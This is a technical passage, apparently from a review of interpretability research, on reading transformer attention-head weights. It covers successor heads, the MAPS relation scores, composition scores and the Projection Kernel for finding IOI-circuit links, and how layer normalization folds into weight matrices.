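The test is more lenient than a top-k test over the whole vocabulary, because "Tuesday" is compared with only six other tokens. The pass rate by chance would be about 14% for days but only 0.5% for numbers. Counting each item once, numbers make up 199 of the 290 items that have a successor, so a head could qualify on numbers alone. Gould and colleagues guarded against this by reporting separate scores for each kind of sequence.

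Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They looked more closely at the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B, L12H0. In the vectors that its OV matrix receives, items whose positions end in the same digit share a component, as "2", "32", "February" and "second" do. When they subtracted the component for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the one for 7, the OV circuit promoted "eighth".

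When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They worked much less well when it was smaller, because the OV circuit gives higher logits to later items in a sequence than to earlier ones.

The team then tested L12H0 on 128 passages of ordinary text by replacing its direct effect on the logits with an average. Cases where the next token was the successor of a token the head attended to accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also completed acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD", and sometimes it copied. About 29% of the reduction fitted none of the team's categories. The weight test had correctly found one function of the head, but a dataset of ordered sequences could not have revealed the acronyms.

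### Scoring relations with MAPS

Elhelo and Geva extended this kind of test to many functions at once. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), represents a function as a set R of token pairs, such as "France" and "Paris" for country to capital. For a head with OV table M, the relation score is

φ_R(M) = (number of pairs (s, t) in R with t among the top k entries of column s) / (number of pairs in R)

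To find heads that suppress the target, they compute the same score on −M. They usually set k to 10, or to 1 for copying, where success is easier. For the Llama-3.1 models, they raise these values to 25 and 3 because the vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens instead of 50,000, with more variants of each word.

They count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. GPT-2's vocabulary has 43 usable country-capital pairs, so a head needs only seven correct capitals to qualify. That threshold is low for a claim that a head "implements" a function, though it is far above the 0.02% expected from a random ranking.

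They scored every head in six models on up to 20 relations, covering factual knowledge, grammar, translation and simple string operations. The number of heads above the threshold varied widely:

| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Phi-2 | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 71 | 25 | 23 | 3 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 26 |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 | 47 | 28 | 8 | 25 |
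| Word to first letter | 4 | 5 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Word to homophone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In GPT-2 small, MAPS recovered all three name movers and both negative name movers from the IOI circuit. It also found 21 other name-copying heads, six of which were known backup name movers. It missed one backup name mover and one backup negative head.

The additional heads may be inactive on IOI sentences. L8H11, for example, has a static score of 0.88 for copying names. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, its actual output put the name in the top k only 23% of the time. After two examples of names mapped to themselves, the figure rose to 92%, so the OV table correctly described what the head can do when it attends to a name.

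The Llama-3.1 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value weights but have their own query and output weights. Each head still has its own OV matrix, W_O^h W_V, so MAPS applies without changes. Because W_V is shared, all heads in a group read the same directions of the residual stream. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in a group often implement the same relation or have opposing effects, with one head promoting what another suppresses.

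### Removing the predicted heads

To test whether these scores matter for the model's answers, Elhelo and Geva ranked the heads by relation score and set the outputs of the top ones to zero at the last position of prompts such as "The capital of France is". For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads. They also checked how removing the relation heads affected other tasks.

| Model and relation | Heads above 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
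|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 3 | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 26 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 12 | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

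In Pythia 12B, removing the relation heads cut accuracy by at least 32% of its original value on all ten relations tested, compared with at most 13% for removing random heads. The effects in the Llama models were often smaller, but still exceeded both comparisons in nine of eleven relations. Some were slight. For example, removing 133 country-to-language heads in Llama-3.1 70B lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90.

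The damage was mostly specific to the relation. Without its 75 capital heads, Pythia 12B lost all its accuracy on capitals and none on the control tasks. However, Elhelo and Geva used only control tasks whose own heads overlapped little with the removed ones, which makes a specific effect more likely. The damage was also less specific for some relations. Removing the first-letter heads from Llama-3.1 8B reduced accuracy on that task from 1.00 to 0.02, but it also reduced accuracy on the control tasks from 0.96 to 0.67.

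These results don't show how often an individual predicted head matters, because the experiment removed heads in bulk, and in most cases many of those heads scored below 15%. An advantage of bulk removal is that it probably takes out many of the backup heads that would otherwise hide an effect. I take the results as good evidence that the ranking puts important heads near the top, but as weak evidence for the 15% threshold.

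### Automatic descriptions

A fixed list of relations misses any function that nobody thought to include. The simplest alternative is to read the largest entries of M, as Dar and colleagues did, but tokens with long embedding vectors tend to dominate them, and many entries may come from a single input token. Elhelo and Geva instead looked for the tokens t with embeddings e_t that the head amplifies most:

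saliency(t) = ‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖

GPT-4o was given the 30 most salient tokens for each head, with the top five outputs for each token, and asked to describe the pattern or state that there was none. It described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One Pythia head maps units of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps "mandibular" to "dental" and "retinal" to "eye". A third maps "Roosevelt" to years in the 1930s and 1940s.

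Five graduate students checked 272 of these heads. They counted a pattern only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 mappings. GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. It rarely missed a real pattern, and in 87% of its errors it described one that the students couldn't see.

That amounts to about 17% of all heads. If the sample is representative, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's descriptions had no visible pattern behind them, and the share of heads with a confirmed pattern is closer to 45% than 62%. Even 45% may be too high, because the students could see GPT-4o's description while they looked for a pattern.

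### Early, middle and late layers

All these readings assume that the layers inside a model use roughly the same directions as the embedding and unembedding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that a vocabulary projection only approximates the information that the final layer could decode linearly.

The evidence for this assumption is weakest in early layers. GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of middle and upper heads, but in only 20% to 60% of heads in the early and last layers. Most heads that passed the relation tests were also in the middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features that the output vocabulary cannot express. A head may also be unreadable because it does something that token pairs can't represent, such as tracking position, so a failed reading doesn't by itself show that the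 directions differ.

For the input side, Elhelo and Geva compared each head's relation score with its real output when it could attend only to the source token. Both measurements use the same OV and unembedding matrices, but the relation score uses a vector computed from the token alone as input, while the real output uses the actual residual stream. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations, so the token's early representation seems to remain largely readable in later layers. However, the correlations pool all layers, so we can't tell from them how closely the two measurements agree for early heads alone.

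The best input vector also differs between models. MAPS worked better with raw embeddings in Llama-3.1 70B, while for the other models it used the output of the first MLP layer.

Several results from Dar and colleagues bear on the same assumption. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights into the vocabulary. The changes in the query, key and value matrices often gave words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes in W_O did not. This is odd because W_O writes directly into the residual stream, where the projection should work best.

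They also compared pairs of BERT models trained from different random starting points. After projection into the vocabulary, each layer's weights matched those of the same layer in the other model. Without projection, the matches looked random. This shows that inner layers keep a stable relation to the embeddings at every depth, but not that the top tokens of a layer's projected weights describe what the layer does.

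A harder test translated one GPT-2 model's hidden states into another's through the vocabulary, with no training. Three of eleven attempts produced a film-review classifier with about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and the other eight failed. The successes occurred only when the translated states came from the top layers.

### Lists that look meaningful by chance

Related tokens have similar embeddings, so even a random direction can produce a list of top-scoring tokens with a theme. Suppose the embeddings of "Monday" and "Tuesday" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. If a random direction scores "Monday" four standard deviations above average, the expected score for "Tuesday" is 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 standard deviations above average. Only about 34 of 50,000 unrelated tokens would score that high, so "Tuesday" and other days would probably appear near the top too, and the direction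 would look like a weekday feature.

The basic safeguard is to put random directions through the same procedure and see how often they also receive a label. Removing known distortions from the token vectors also helps. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's vector and scale the result to length 1, which moves less interpretable tokens down the list. They then rank tokens by how much of this length lies in the subspace the head writes to, so the ranking doesn't depend on the sign or choice of individual directions. In GPT-2 small, a natural reference value is the length a random 64-dimensional subspace would capture, about √(64/768), or 0.29.

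For MAPS, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones whose entries had the same average and spread in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix passed the 15% threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 trained heads. This rules out luck as the main explanation for the relation heads.

The random-matrix baseline doesn't rule out that a head passes by loosely copying meaning. Such a head would promote the neighbours of "France", which may well include "Paris". Elhelo and Geva intended the baseline to address this kind of similarity between embeddings, but a random matrix scrambles the embeddings, so it can't produce the effect. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads known for copying names also passed the tests for country to capital and country to language, which is consistent with loose copying. A stronger control would be a matrix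 that copies its input through 64 randomly chosen dimensions.

Elhelo and Geva also used their random matrices only for the relation scores, so it is unknown how often GPT-4o would find a pattern in lists from a random matrix. This question is more pressing because GPT-4o tends to see patterns that people don't.

*Small Singular Values Matter* uses a different kind of null model, comparing singular values with those that random matrix theory predicts for weights without any information. In trained transformers, both the largest and smallest values depart from the prediction, which suggests that reading only the top few singular vectors may miss some of what the model learned. Such a comparison can show that training shaped a direction, but not that its label is right.

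*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* checks the labels against text. A language model writes an explanation of each singular direction from the 16 passages that activate it most, out of five million tokens. The explanation is then scored on 28 examples, eight that activate the direction and 20 random ones that don't. A label that only sounds plausible should score badly, but the method requires text, and the main advantage of reading weights is that it doesn't.

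## 2024 to 2026: Finding connections between heads in full language models

Knowing what each head copies does not explain how heads work together. In the IOI circuit, the name movers pick the right name only because earlier heads steer their attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found these interactions by patching. Composition scores, which had picked out the induction circuit in a two-layer model, should reveal them in the weights. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Talking Heads*, but pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

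### Why a real link barely changes the score

The reason is easiest to see if we write the composition score in terms of singular vectors. Suppose the earlier head writes along unit vectors u_j and the later head reads along unit vectors v_i. Then

score² = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j (v_i · u_j)²

where p_i is the share of the later matrix's squared singular values that belongs to v_i, and q_j is the same for u_j in the earlier matrix. The p_i sum to 1, and so do the q_j.

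The random baseline of 0.036 follows from this formula. The squared cosines between u_j and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small. Because the weights sum to 1, the squared score has the same average, and the square root of 1/768 is about 0.036.

Now suppose two heads share exactly one direction, their other 63 directions are random, and all singular values are equal. Every p_i and q_j is then 1/64, and

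score² ≈ (1 + 63²/767) / 64² = 6.17 / 4,096

which gives a score of 0.039. A perfect one-dimensional channel has raised it by 0.003. If the shared direction had half the singular value of the others in both heads, the score would round to 0.036 again.

An increase of 0.003 would still be detectable if all other pairs were random, because random heads with equal singular values vary by only about 0.0004 around the baseline. Trained heads vary far more. Suppose two heads each have one dominant direction with 20% of the squared singular values, and these directions happen to lie 60 degrees apart. That overlap alone adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.01, to the squared score. The pair scores about 0.106, almost three times the score of the pair with the perfect channel.

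GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so there are many opportunities for such overlaps. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that the norms of its QK matrices are largest in the first layer and then shrink with depth, while those of its OV matrices grow. V-composition scores still tend to be lower for pairs with larger norms (rank correlation −0.39), even though dividing by the norms should correct for differences in size.

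The two-layer model was probably an easier case because the heads in its main link shared many dimensions, which can raise the score well above the baseline. An induction head needs many dimensions to read what the previous-token head wrote because it has to match any token in the vocabulary. A link that only indicates which of two names to avoid can fit into one dimension.

### Scoring one component at a time

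Merullo and colleagues therefore split each matrix into its singular components and scored them separately. For one component σ u v^T of an earlier head's OV matrix, the Q-composition score becomes

‖W_QK^T σ u v^T‖ / (‖W_QK‖ σ) = ‖W_QK^T u‖ / ‖W_QK‖

The singular value σ cancels, so a weak component can score as high as a strong one. The random baseline is still 0.036. In the example with one shared direction, the component that carries the channel now scores 1/√64, or 0.125, while the other 63 stay near the baseline.

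They applied this to known links in the IOI circuit. Four inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) change the queries of the name mover L9H9 so that it attends less to the repeated name. In each inhibition head, one component scored much higher than the rest. Component 2 of L8H6, counting from zero in order of singular value, scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.

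The inhibition heads in turn receive information from L3H0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. This link is V-composition through two components of L3H0. On random text with inserted repetitions, the directions of these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

Merullo and colleagues found nothing comparable for K-composition with this method. When they tested the link from the previous-token head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5, no component stood out. This would be expected if the link carries token identities spread over many dimensions. In that case, the result rules out a narrow link but is little evidence about whether a link exists.

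They also could not compute Q- and K-composition scores for models with RoPE, where no single QK matrix covers all distances between tokens. V-composition doesn't have this problem, and in Pythia-160M they found an induction head whose output fed strongly into a single component of an inhibition head.

### Interventions on the channels

To test whether GPT-2 uses these components, Merullo and colleagues removed a component from a head by setting its singular value to zero. They measured how much more L9H9 attended to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring component generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, but it had little effect for L7H3.

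A stricter version kept only one component in each inhibition head. Keeping the highest-scoring component reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping the one with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The channel is therefore not the direction in which these heads write most strongly, which helps explain why scores for whole heads did not reveal it.

They then replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one component's output direction, so the head could no longer pass on anything from the prompt. Scaling component 1 of L8H10 one way made L9H9 attend less to the first name, and scaling it the other way made L9H9 attend less to the second. This happened whichever name was correct, so the channel carries a position in the prompt rather than the identity of a name. Random heads and other components had no such effect.

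Interventions on single directions can mislead, because an artificial value may trigger a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. As a check, the team swapped the values along the inhibition channels between nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead and changed the answer in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimized for this purpose achieved 111.5% and 45.1%. The channels come close to those results without optimization, though the team had taken the heads from a known circuit and used the weights only to choose the components.

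The same channels matter in a second task. A prompt lists some objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. The team varied three inhibition components together and found a separate region of values for each position in the list. These regions became small and fragmented with nine or ten objects. With three objects, setting the components to suitable values raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. The team had to know the correct object's position to choose those values, so the result shows control over attention but doesn't offer a practical way to improve the model.

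Starting from the weights alone is harder. The team could pick out much of the IOI circuit from component 6 of L7H9, but they judged this by eye. When they searched for unknown inputs to L9H9's queries, component 0 of L8H3, a head outside the known circuit, scored highest.

L8H3 attends to words that would fit the current sentence, such as an earlier "pork" after "I am eating". In a small test set, it gave about 35% of its attention to suitable nouns and 5% to unsuitable ones. The link from L8H3 to L9H9 was the strongest in the weights, but its measured effect was weak. When the team pushed the residual stream along the component's output direction, L9H9's attention to the same words rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and not consistently.

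*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) extends the decomposition to MLP weights as well as QK and OV matrices. It treats singular directions as having separate functions, so a single head can have several.

### Choosing components with the input

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, also use singular vectors, but let each prompt determine which ones matter. They split the attention score between two residual vectors into 64 terms:

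x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

Here u_k and v_k are the singular vectors of W_QK. The full method adds an extra coordinate to include the biases. Franco and Crovella treat the largest group of terms that add up to zero or less as noise. If the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the last four cancel, and the first two add up to the whole score of 9.

When a GPT-2 head gave more than half of its attention to one token, 20 or fewer terms usually remained, and often only two or three. The pattern was similar on unrelated text. However, the rule produces small sets even from random terms, so these counts are less striking than they seem. If 64 random numbers of both signs have a moderately positive sum, the few largest typically add up to at least that sum.

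The particular terms that remain are better evidence. L8H6 used about the same six components across 256 IOI prompts. L4H11, which only has to find the previous position, relied mainly on one component. L3H0 used a broad set, as expected of a head that compares whole token identities.

To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella project the outputs of all earlier heads onto the remaining directions. They keep the smallest group of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution, then repeat the procedure for each head in that group. The filtering made L8H6 stand out clearly from the many unrelated heads that otherwise seemed to contribute to the name movers.

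When filtered to its most frequent links, the trace contained 69% of the heads in the published IOI circuit, and 52% of the trace's heads belonged to that circuit. Some of the trace's other heads may also belong in the circuit. L2H8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds into both L4H11 and L8H6.

They tested the links by subtracting the selected signal from the residual stream or adding it a second time. Almost all the subtractions reduced the correct name's lead, and additions increased it. For comparison, they made the same changes along randomly chosen singular vectors of the same head. The changes typically altered the length of the residual vector by less than 1%, so their effects are good evidence that the selected directions matter.

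This method takes its axes from the weights but needs a prompt to determine which of them matter. Franco and Crovella found that the relevant set changes with the input. They see this as the main difference from the work of Merullo and colleagues, who chose one or two components by hand and mostly used scores that do not depend on data.

Later work keeps this combination. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a single attention decision back to token embeddings and MLPs as well as earlier heads. It reports that the circuits are less noisy and that their signals can often be described briefly in plain language.

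*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example of why weights alone are not enough. One part of a query matrix responds strongly to forms of the verb "to be" but has no causal importance on some of them. It affects attention only when a part of the key matrix that interacts strongly with it in the weights is also active on an earlier token.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues returned to using weights alone. They measured how much an earlier head's output subspace overlaps with one of a later head's input subspaces, treating all 64 dimensions equally. A head's W_O defines its output subspace, the subspace of the residual stream it can write to, and its W_Q, W_K and W_V define its input subspaces, which it can read from.

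The overlap can be described by principal angles. Take one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between them, θ_1, is as small as possible. Then find the closest pair among the vectors perpendicular to the first pair, which gives θ_2, and continue until there are 64 angles. The Projection Kernel adds up their squared cosines:

PK = Σ cos² θ_i = ‖U^T U'‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of U' do the same for the other. Two planes in three-dimensional space, tilted by 60 degrees, share a line, so their angles are 0 and 60 degrees and the kernel is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. For two GPT-2 heads, the kernel ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones.

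The kernel is closely related to the composition score. The matrix P = U U^T projects vectors onto a subspace, and its 64 nonzero singular values are all 1. Its norm is therefore √64, or 8, and the composition score of two such projections is

‖P'P‖ / (8 × 8) = √PK / 64

So if every singular value is set to 1, the kernel equals the squared composition score times 64². For random subspaces it averages 64²/768, or 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The heads that shared one exact direction have a kernel of 6.17, almost eight standard deviations above that average.

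The kernel also leaves out matrices that don't affect the overlap. A Q-composition score includes the earlier head's W_V and the later head's W_K, while the kernel uses only the earlier head's W_O and the later head's W_Q. Replacing W_Q with A W_Q for an invertible A leaves the subspace of W_Q unchanged, so the kernel doesn't depend on how training happens to split a QK matrix into two factors. RoPE rotations don't change the subspace either.

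Yamagiwa and colleagues first tried the kernel on a two-layer attention-only model. The kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, which linked the two main previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs, and was relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

They then used a control that needs no labelled circuit. We would expect an earlier head's output to align with a later head's inputs, but there is less reason to expect an earlier head's values to align with a later head's output. In GPT-2 small, kernel values for the output-input pairings differed strongly from those of random subspaces, while kernel values for the value-output pairings were much closer. Even the value-output pairings had a noticeably different spread from the one predicted for random subspaces, so the figure of eight standard deviations should not be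 read as a significance test for trained heads.

### Agreement with the IOI circuit

Across all 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small, the kernel and the composition score rank pairs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.885 for Q-composition, 0.844 for K-composition and 0.866 for V-composition. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. Part of this drop comes from the selection, which removes every pair that scores low on both measures. But researchers usually examine only the highest-scoring pairs, so the choice of measure matters a great deal.

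The kernel's 20 highest Q-composition pairs include links from the inhibition head L8H10 to the name mover L9H6 and two backup name movers. None of these links are in the composition score's top 30. For K-composition, the kernel gives high values to links from the previous-token heads L4H11 and L5H6 to induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component for this type of link.

To test the measures systematically, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small with roles from the IOI task. They ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and scored how early the labelled heads appeared, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A random order of these 144 heads would score about 0.25, the fraction that are labelled.

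| Measure | GPT-2, Q | GPT-2, K | GPT-2, V | GPT-2, average | BLOOM-560M, average | Qwen2-0.5B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
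| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

The simplified score uses only the matrix that writes to the residual stream and the one that reads from it, such as W_O and W_Q, but keeps their singular values. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of how alike two matrices are.

In GPT-2 small, the ordinary composition score does little better than chance. The kernel is clearly better for Q- and K-composition but not for V-composition, where both general measures beat it. The kernel also has the best average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, where Yamagiwa and colleagues used labels from other researchers' work on the IOI task.

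Ignoring singular values explains only part of the kernel's advantage over the composition score. The simplified score achieves about two thirds of the kernel's improvement in BLOOM and about half in Qwen2, so much of the composition score's noise in these two models seems to come from its extra matrices. In GPT-2, the simplified score achieves less than a third of the improvement.

### Scores that change when the model does not

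Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that composition scores depend on how the model's weights are written. Interpretability software often simplifies weights before analysis, for example by folding layer normalization's gains into the next matrix and removing output that normalization would discard anyway. These changes don't affect the model's predictions, but they can considerably change the singular values and norms of its weight matrices.

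They drew the 20 highest-scoring links of each composition type, 60 in total, before and after such preprocessing:

| Measure | Weights | Links between two labelled heads | Links with at least one labelled head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | Original | 18 | 42 |
| Projection Kernel | Preprocessed | 17 | 41 |
| Composition score | Original | 3 | 20 |
| Composition score | Preprocessed | 0 | 9 |

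Random pairs would give roughly 4 and 26. The composition score does much worse than that with preprocessed weights, even though these weights more accurately describe what a later head receives.

The kernel is more stable here, but not in general. In a toy example with heads of dimension one, the earlier head writes along (1, 1) and the later head reads along the same vector. The composition score and the kernel are both 1, their maximum. Suppose we double the first coordinate of the reading vector, halve its second, and do the opposite to the writing vector. The vectors become (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Their dot product is still 2, so the signal is the same, but the composition score falls to 2/4.25, or 0.47, and the kernel falls to the square of that, 0.22.

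Such rescaling changes angles in the residual stream, which both measures depend on. Yamagiwa and colleagues prove that rotations don't affect the kernel, but stretching some directions more than others can change it. The kernel's stability in GPT-2 was shown empirically, for one kind of preprocessing.

### A hub in layer 4

L4H7 also stood out in the kernel's results, though it has no role in the IOI circuit. Many earlier heads write into the subspace that its values read, and many later heads read from the subspace it writes to. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that L4H7 was an identity head, which attends to its own position and so passes on information already there.

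They tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens. L4H7 gave an average of 36% of its attention to the current token, the sixth-highest figure in the model. The five heads with higher averages, all in the first two layers, ranged from 64% to 97%. The guess was therefore partly right, though "identity head" describes those five much better than it describes L4H7.

L4H7's contribution remains unclear. The residual stream already carries information forward without attention heads, so a relay might add nothing, and Yamagiwa and colleagues say that separating the head's contribution from the residual stream's needs further analysis. L4H7 might instead erase information, as Elhage and colleagues suspected of some heads that attend to the current token. The kernel can't distinguish these possibilities because flipping the sign of W_O leaves the subspace unchanged. A natural next step would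 be to check the eigenvalues of the OV circuit and then ablate the head.

### What the kernel discards

The kernel ignores singular values, so it gives a direction that a head barely uses the same weight as the head's dominant one. Suppose one pair of heads shares only its dominant direction, which accounts for 99% of the sum of squared singular values in both heads, and another pair shares only a direction that both heads barely use. If the remaining directions are random, the kernel is about 6.17 for both pairs, but the composition score is 0.99 for the first pair and 0.036 for the second.

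One reason to accept some of this loss is that the inhibition channels' components did not have the largest singular values. For narrow links like these, however, scoring components separately is more informative than either whole-head measure. Merullo and colleagues used this method to find the V-composition link from L3H0, a duplicate-token head, to the inhibition heads. None of the kernel's 20 highest V-composition pairs connects a duplicate-token head to an inhibition head.

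### Is a known circuit a fair test?

The comparison with the IOI circuit measures how well the kernel finds heads that matter on one task. A weight-based measure should find links that the model uses on any text, so a high-scoring link between unlabelled heads may be real but still counts as a mistake. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may capture relationships missing from the IOI labels and suggest testing on more tasks with known circuits.

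Some of the labels also come from attention patterns rather than patching. Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed the lists of previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads from attention on random text, and 12 of the 36 labelled heads were not in the original circuit. Each head has only one label, although L10H7, for example, both suppresses copying and scores fairly high as an induction head.

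More importantly, the ranking test counts a pair in a measure's favour when both heads have labels, even if nobody has shown that they interact. For example, 22 of linear CKA's 60 highest-scoring links join two labelled heads, compared with 18 of the kernel's, but they are concentrated in the late layers and miss relationships that involve early heads.

The known circuit is a reasonable test of whether a measure recovers established links, but it gives little evidence about whether the measure's other links are false. A better test, suggested by Franco and Crovella's interventions, would be to take the highest-scoring links, remove the part of the earlier head's output that lies in the shared directions, and compare the effect on the later head with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues report no such test for the kernel.

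## 2021 to 2025: What layer normalization changes in a weight reading

Yamagiwa and colleagues preprocessed GPT-2's weights, partly by folding layer normalization into them, and this preprocessing changed the composition scores they computed. The model's attention heads and unembedding take a normalized copy of the residual stream as input, so an analysis of the unfolded matrices assumes the wrong input. Folding corrects this exactly, except for the division by σ, each token's own scale.

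### What folds exactly

Let z be a residual vector with d entries. Subtracting the mean is a linear step, which we can write as a matrix C = I − 11^T/d, where 1 is the vector of ones. Multiplying by the learned gains γ is another linear step, with a diagonal matrix D_γ. Layer normalization is then

LN(z) = D_γ C z / σ + β

and a head's query is

W_Q LN(z) + b_Q = (W_Q D_γ C) z / σ + (b_Q + W_Q β)

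where b_Q is a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. The first bracket replaces W_Q and the second replaces the bias. W_K and W_V fold in the same way, and W_U absorbs the gains and offsets of the final normalization, which comes just before it.

| Step | Where it goes | Depends on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Centring, C | Matrices that read from the stream, or those that write to it | No |
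| Gain, γ | W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_U | No |
| Offset, β | Biases of the queries, keys, values and logits | No |
| Division by σ | Nowhere | Yes |

The gains can greatly change a reading. Leaving centring aside, suppose a head has W_K = (1, 1) and the gains are 3 and 0.1. In the raw matrix, the head's keys appear to use both coordinates equally. Folding in the gains gives (3, 0.1), so the second coordinate hardly matters.

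Centring removes only the component along the vector of ones, but this component can also mislead a reader of the weights. In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) trained a one-layer model to name the most frequent token in a sequence, which requires equal attention to every position. The model learned to point its queries along the vector of ones. Centred keys are all perpendicular to that vector, so they all score zero. The QK matrix of such a head would have large entries before folding, and folding removes them so that the matrix correctly shows uniform attention.

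Many newer models, including Llama 3, use RMSNorm, which has no centring and usually no offset. It divides z by its root mean square, √(|z|²/d), and applies the gains, so only D_γ needs folding. For a vector with mean zero, the root mean square equals σ, so once we have centred everything that writes to the stream, LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the same scale. In TransformerLens, an interpretability library, the `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module handles both cases and skips centring and offset folding for RMSNorm.

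From here on, W_QK, W_OV and W_U stand for the folded matrices.

In the first layer, we may be able to compute even the scale σ in advance. If the stream holds only a token's embedding there, we can do this by normalizing each column of W_E once. Elhage and colleagues did this for the skip-trigrams in their one-layer models. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the embedding first, so its first-layer scale also varies with position.

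### How scales change attention

Leaving out biases and the constant division by the square root of the head's dimension, the attention score between positions i and j is

x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j)

The query's scale σ_i divides every score in the row, like the temperature setting that makes a model's output more or less random. A larger σ_i spreads attention more evenly but keeps the keys in the same order. Each key has its own scale σ_j, however, and this can change the order:

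| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 6 | 5 |
| Key's scale | 3 | 2 |
| Score, query scale 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Attention, query scale 1 | 38% | 62% |
| Score, query scale 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Attention, query scale 2 | 44% | 56% |

The raw scores would have given key A 73% of the attention. The QK matrix alone doesn't show the flip, because σ_j depends on the whole residual vector, including parts that the head doesn't use. If an MLP layer wrote something at key B's position that was irrelevant to this head and doubled B's scale to 4, B's score would fall to 1.25 and A would again score higher.

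In practice, such flips may be uncommon between ordinary tokens. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) notes that σ doesn't vary much in GPT-2, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger. The first position is important because many heads attend to it. Normalization shrinks the contribution of that token's identity far more than it does at other positions, so a score computed from the token's embedding is probably a poor guide.

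Scaling also affects which keys can get the highest attention score. If three keys lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, no query can rank the middle one first, because scores are linear. Brody and colleagues call such keys "unselectable". Normalization (before gains) gives every vector the same length, √d, which puts all keys on a sphere, where none lies between the others. In a four-layer model with an eight-dimensional stream, 32% to 51% of keys in each layer were unselectable without the scaling step, and none were with it.

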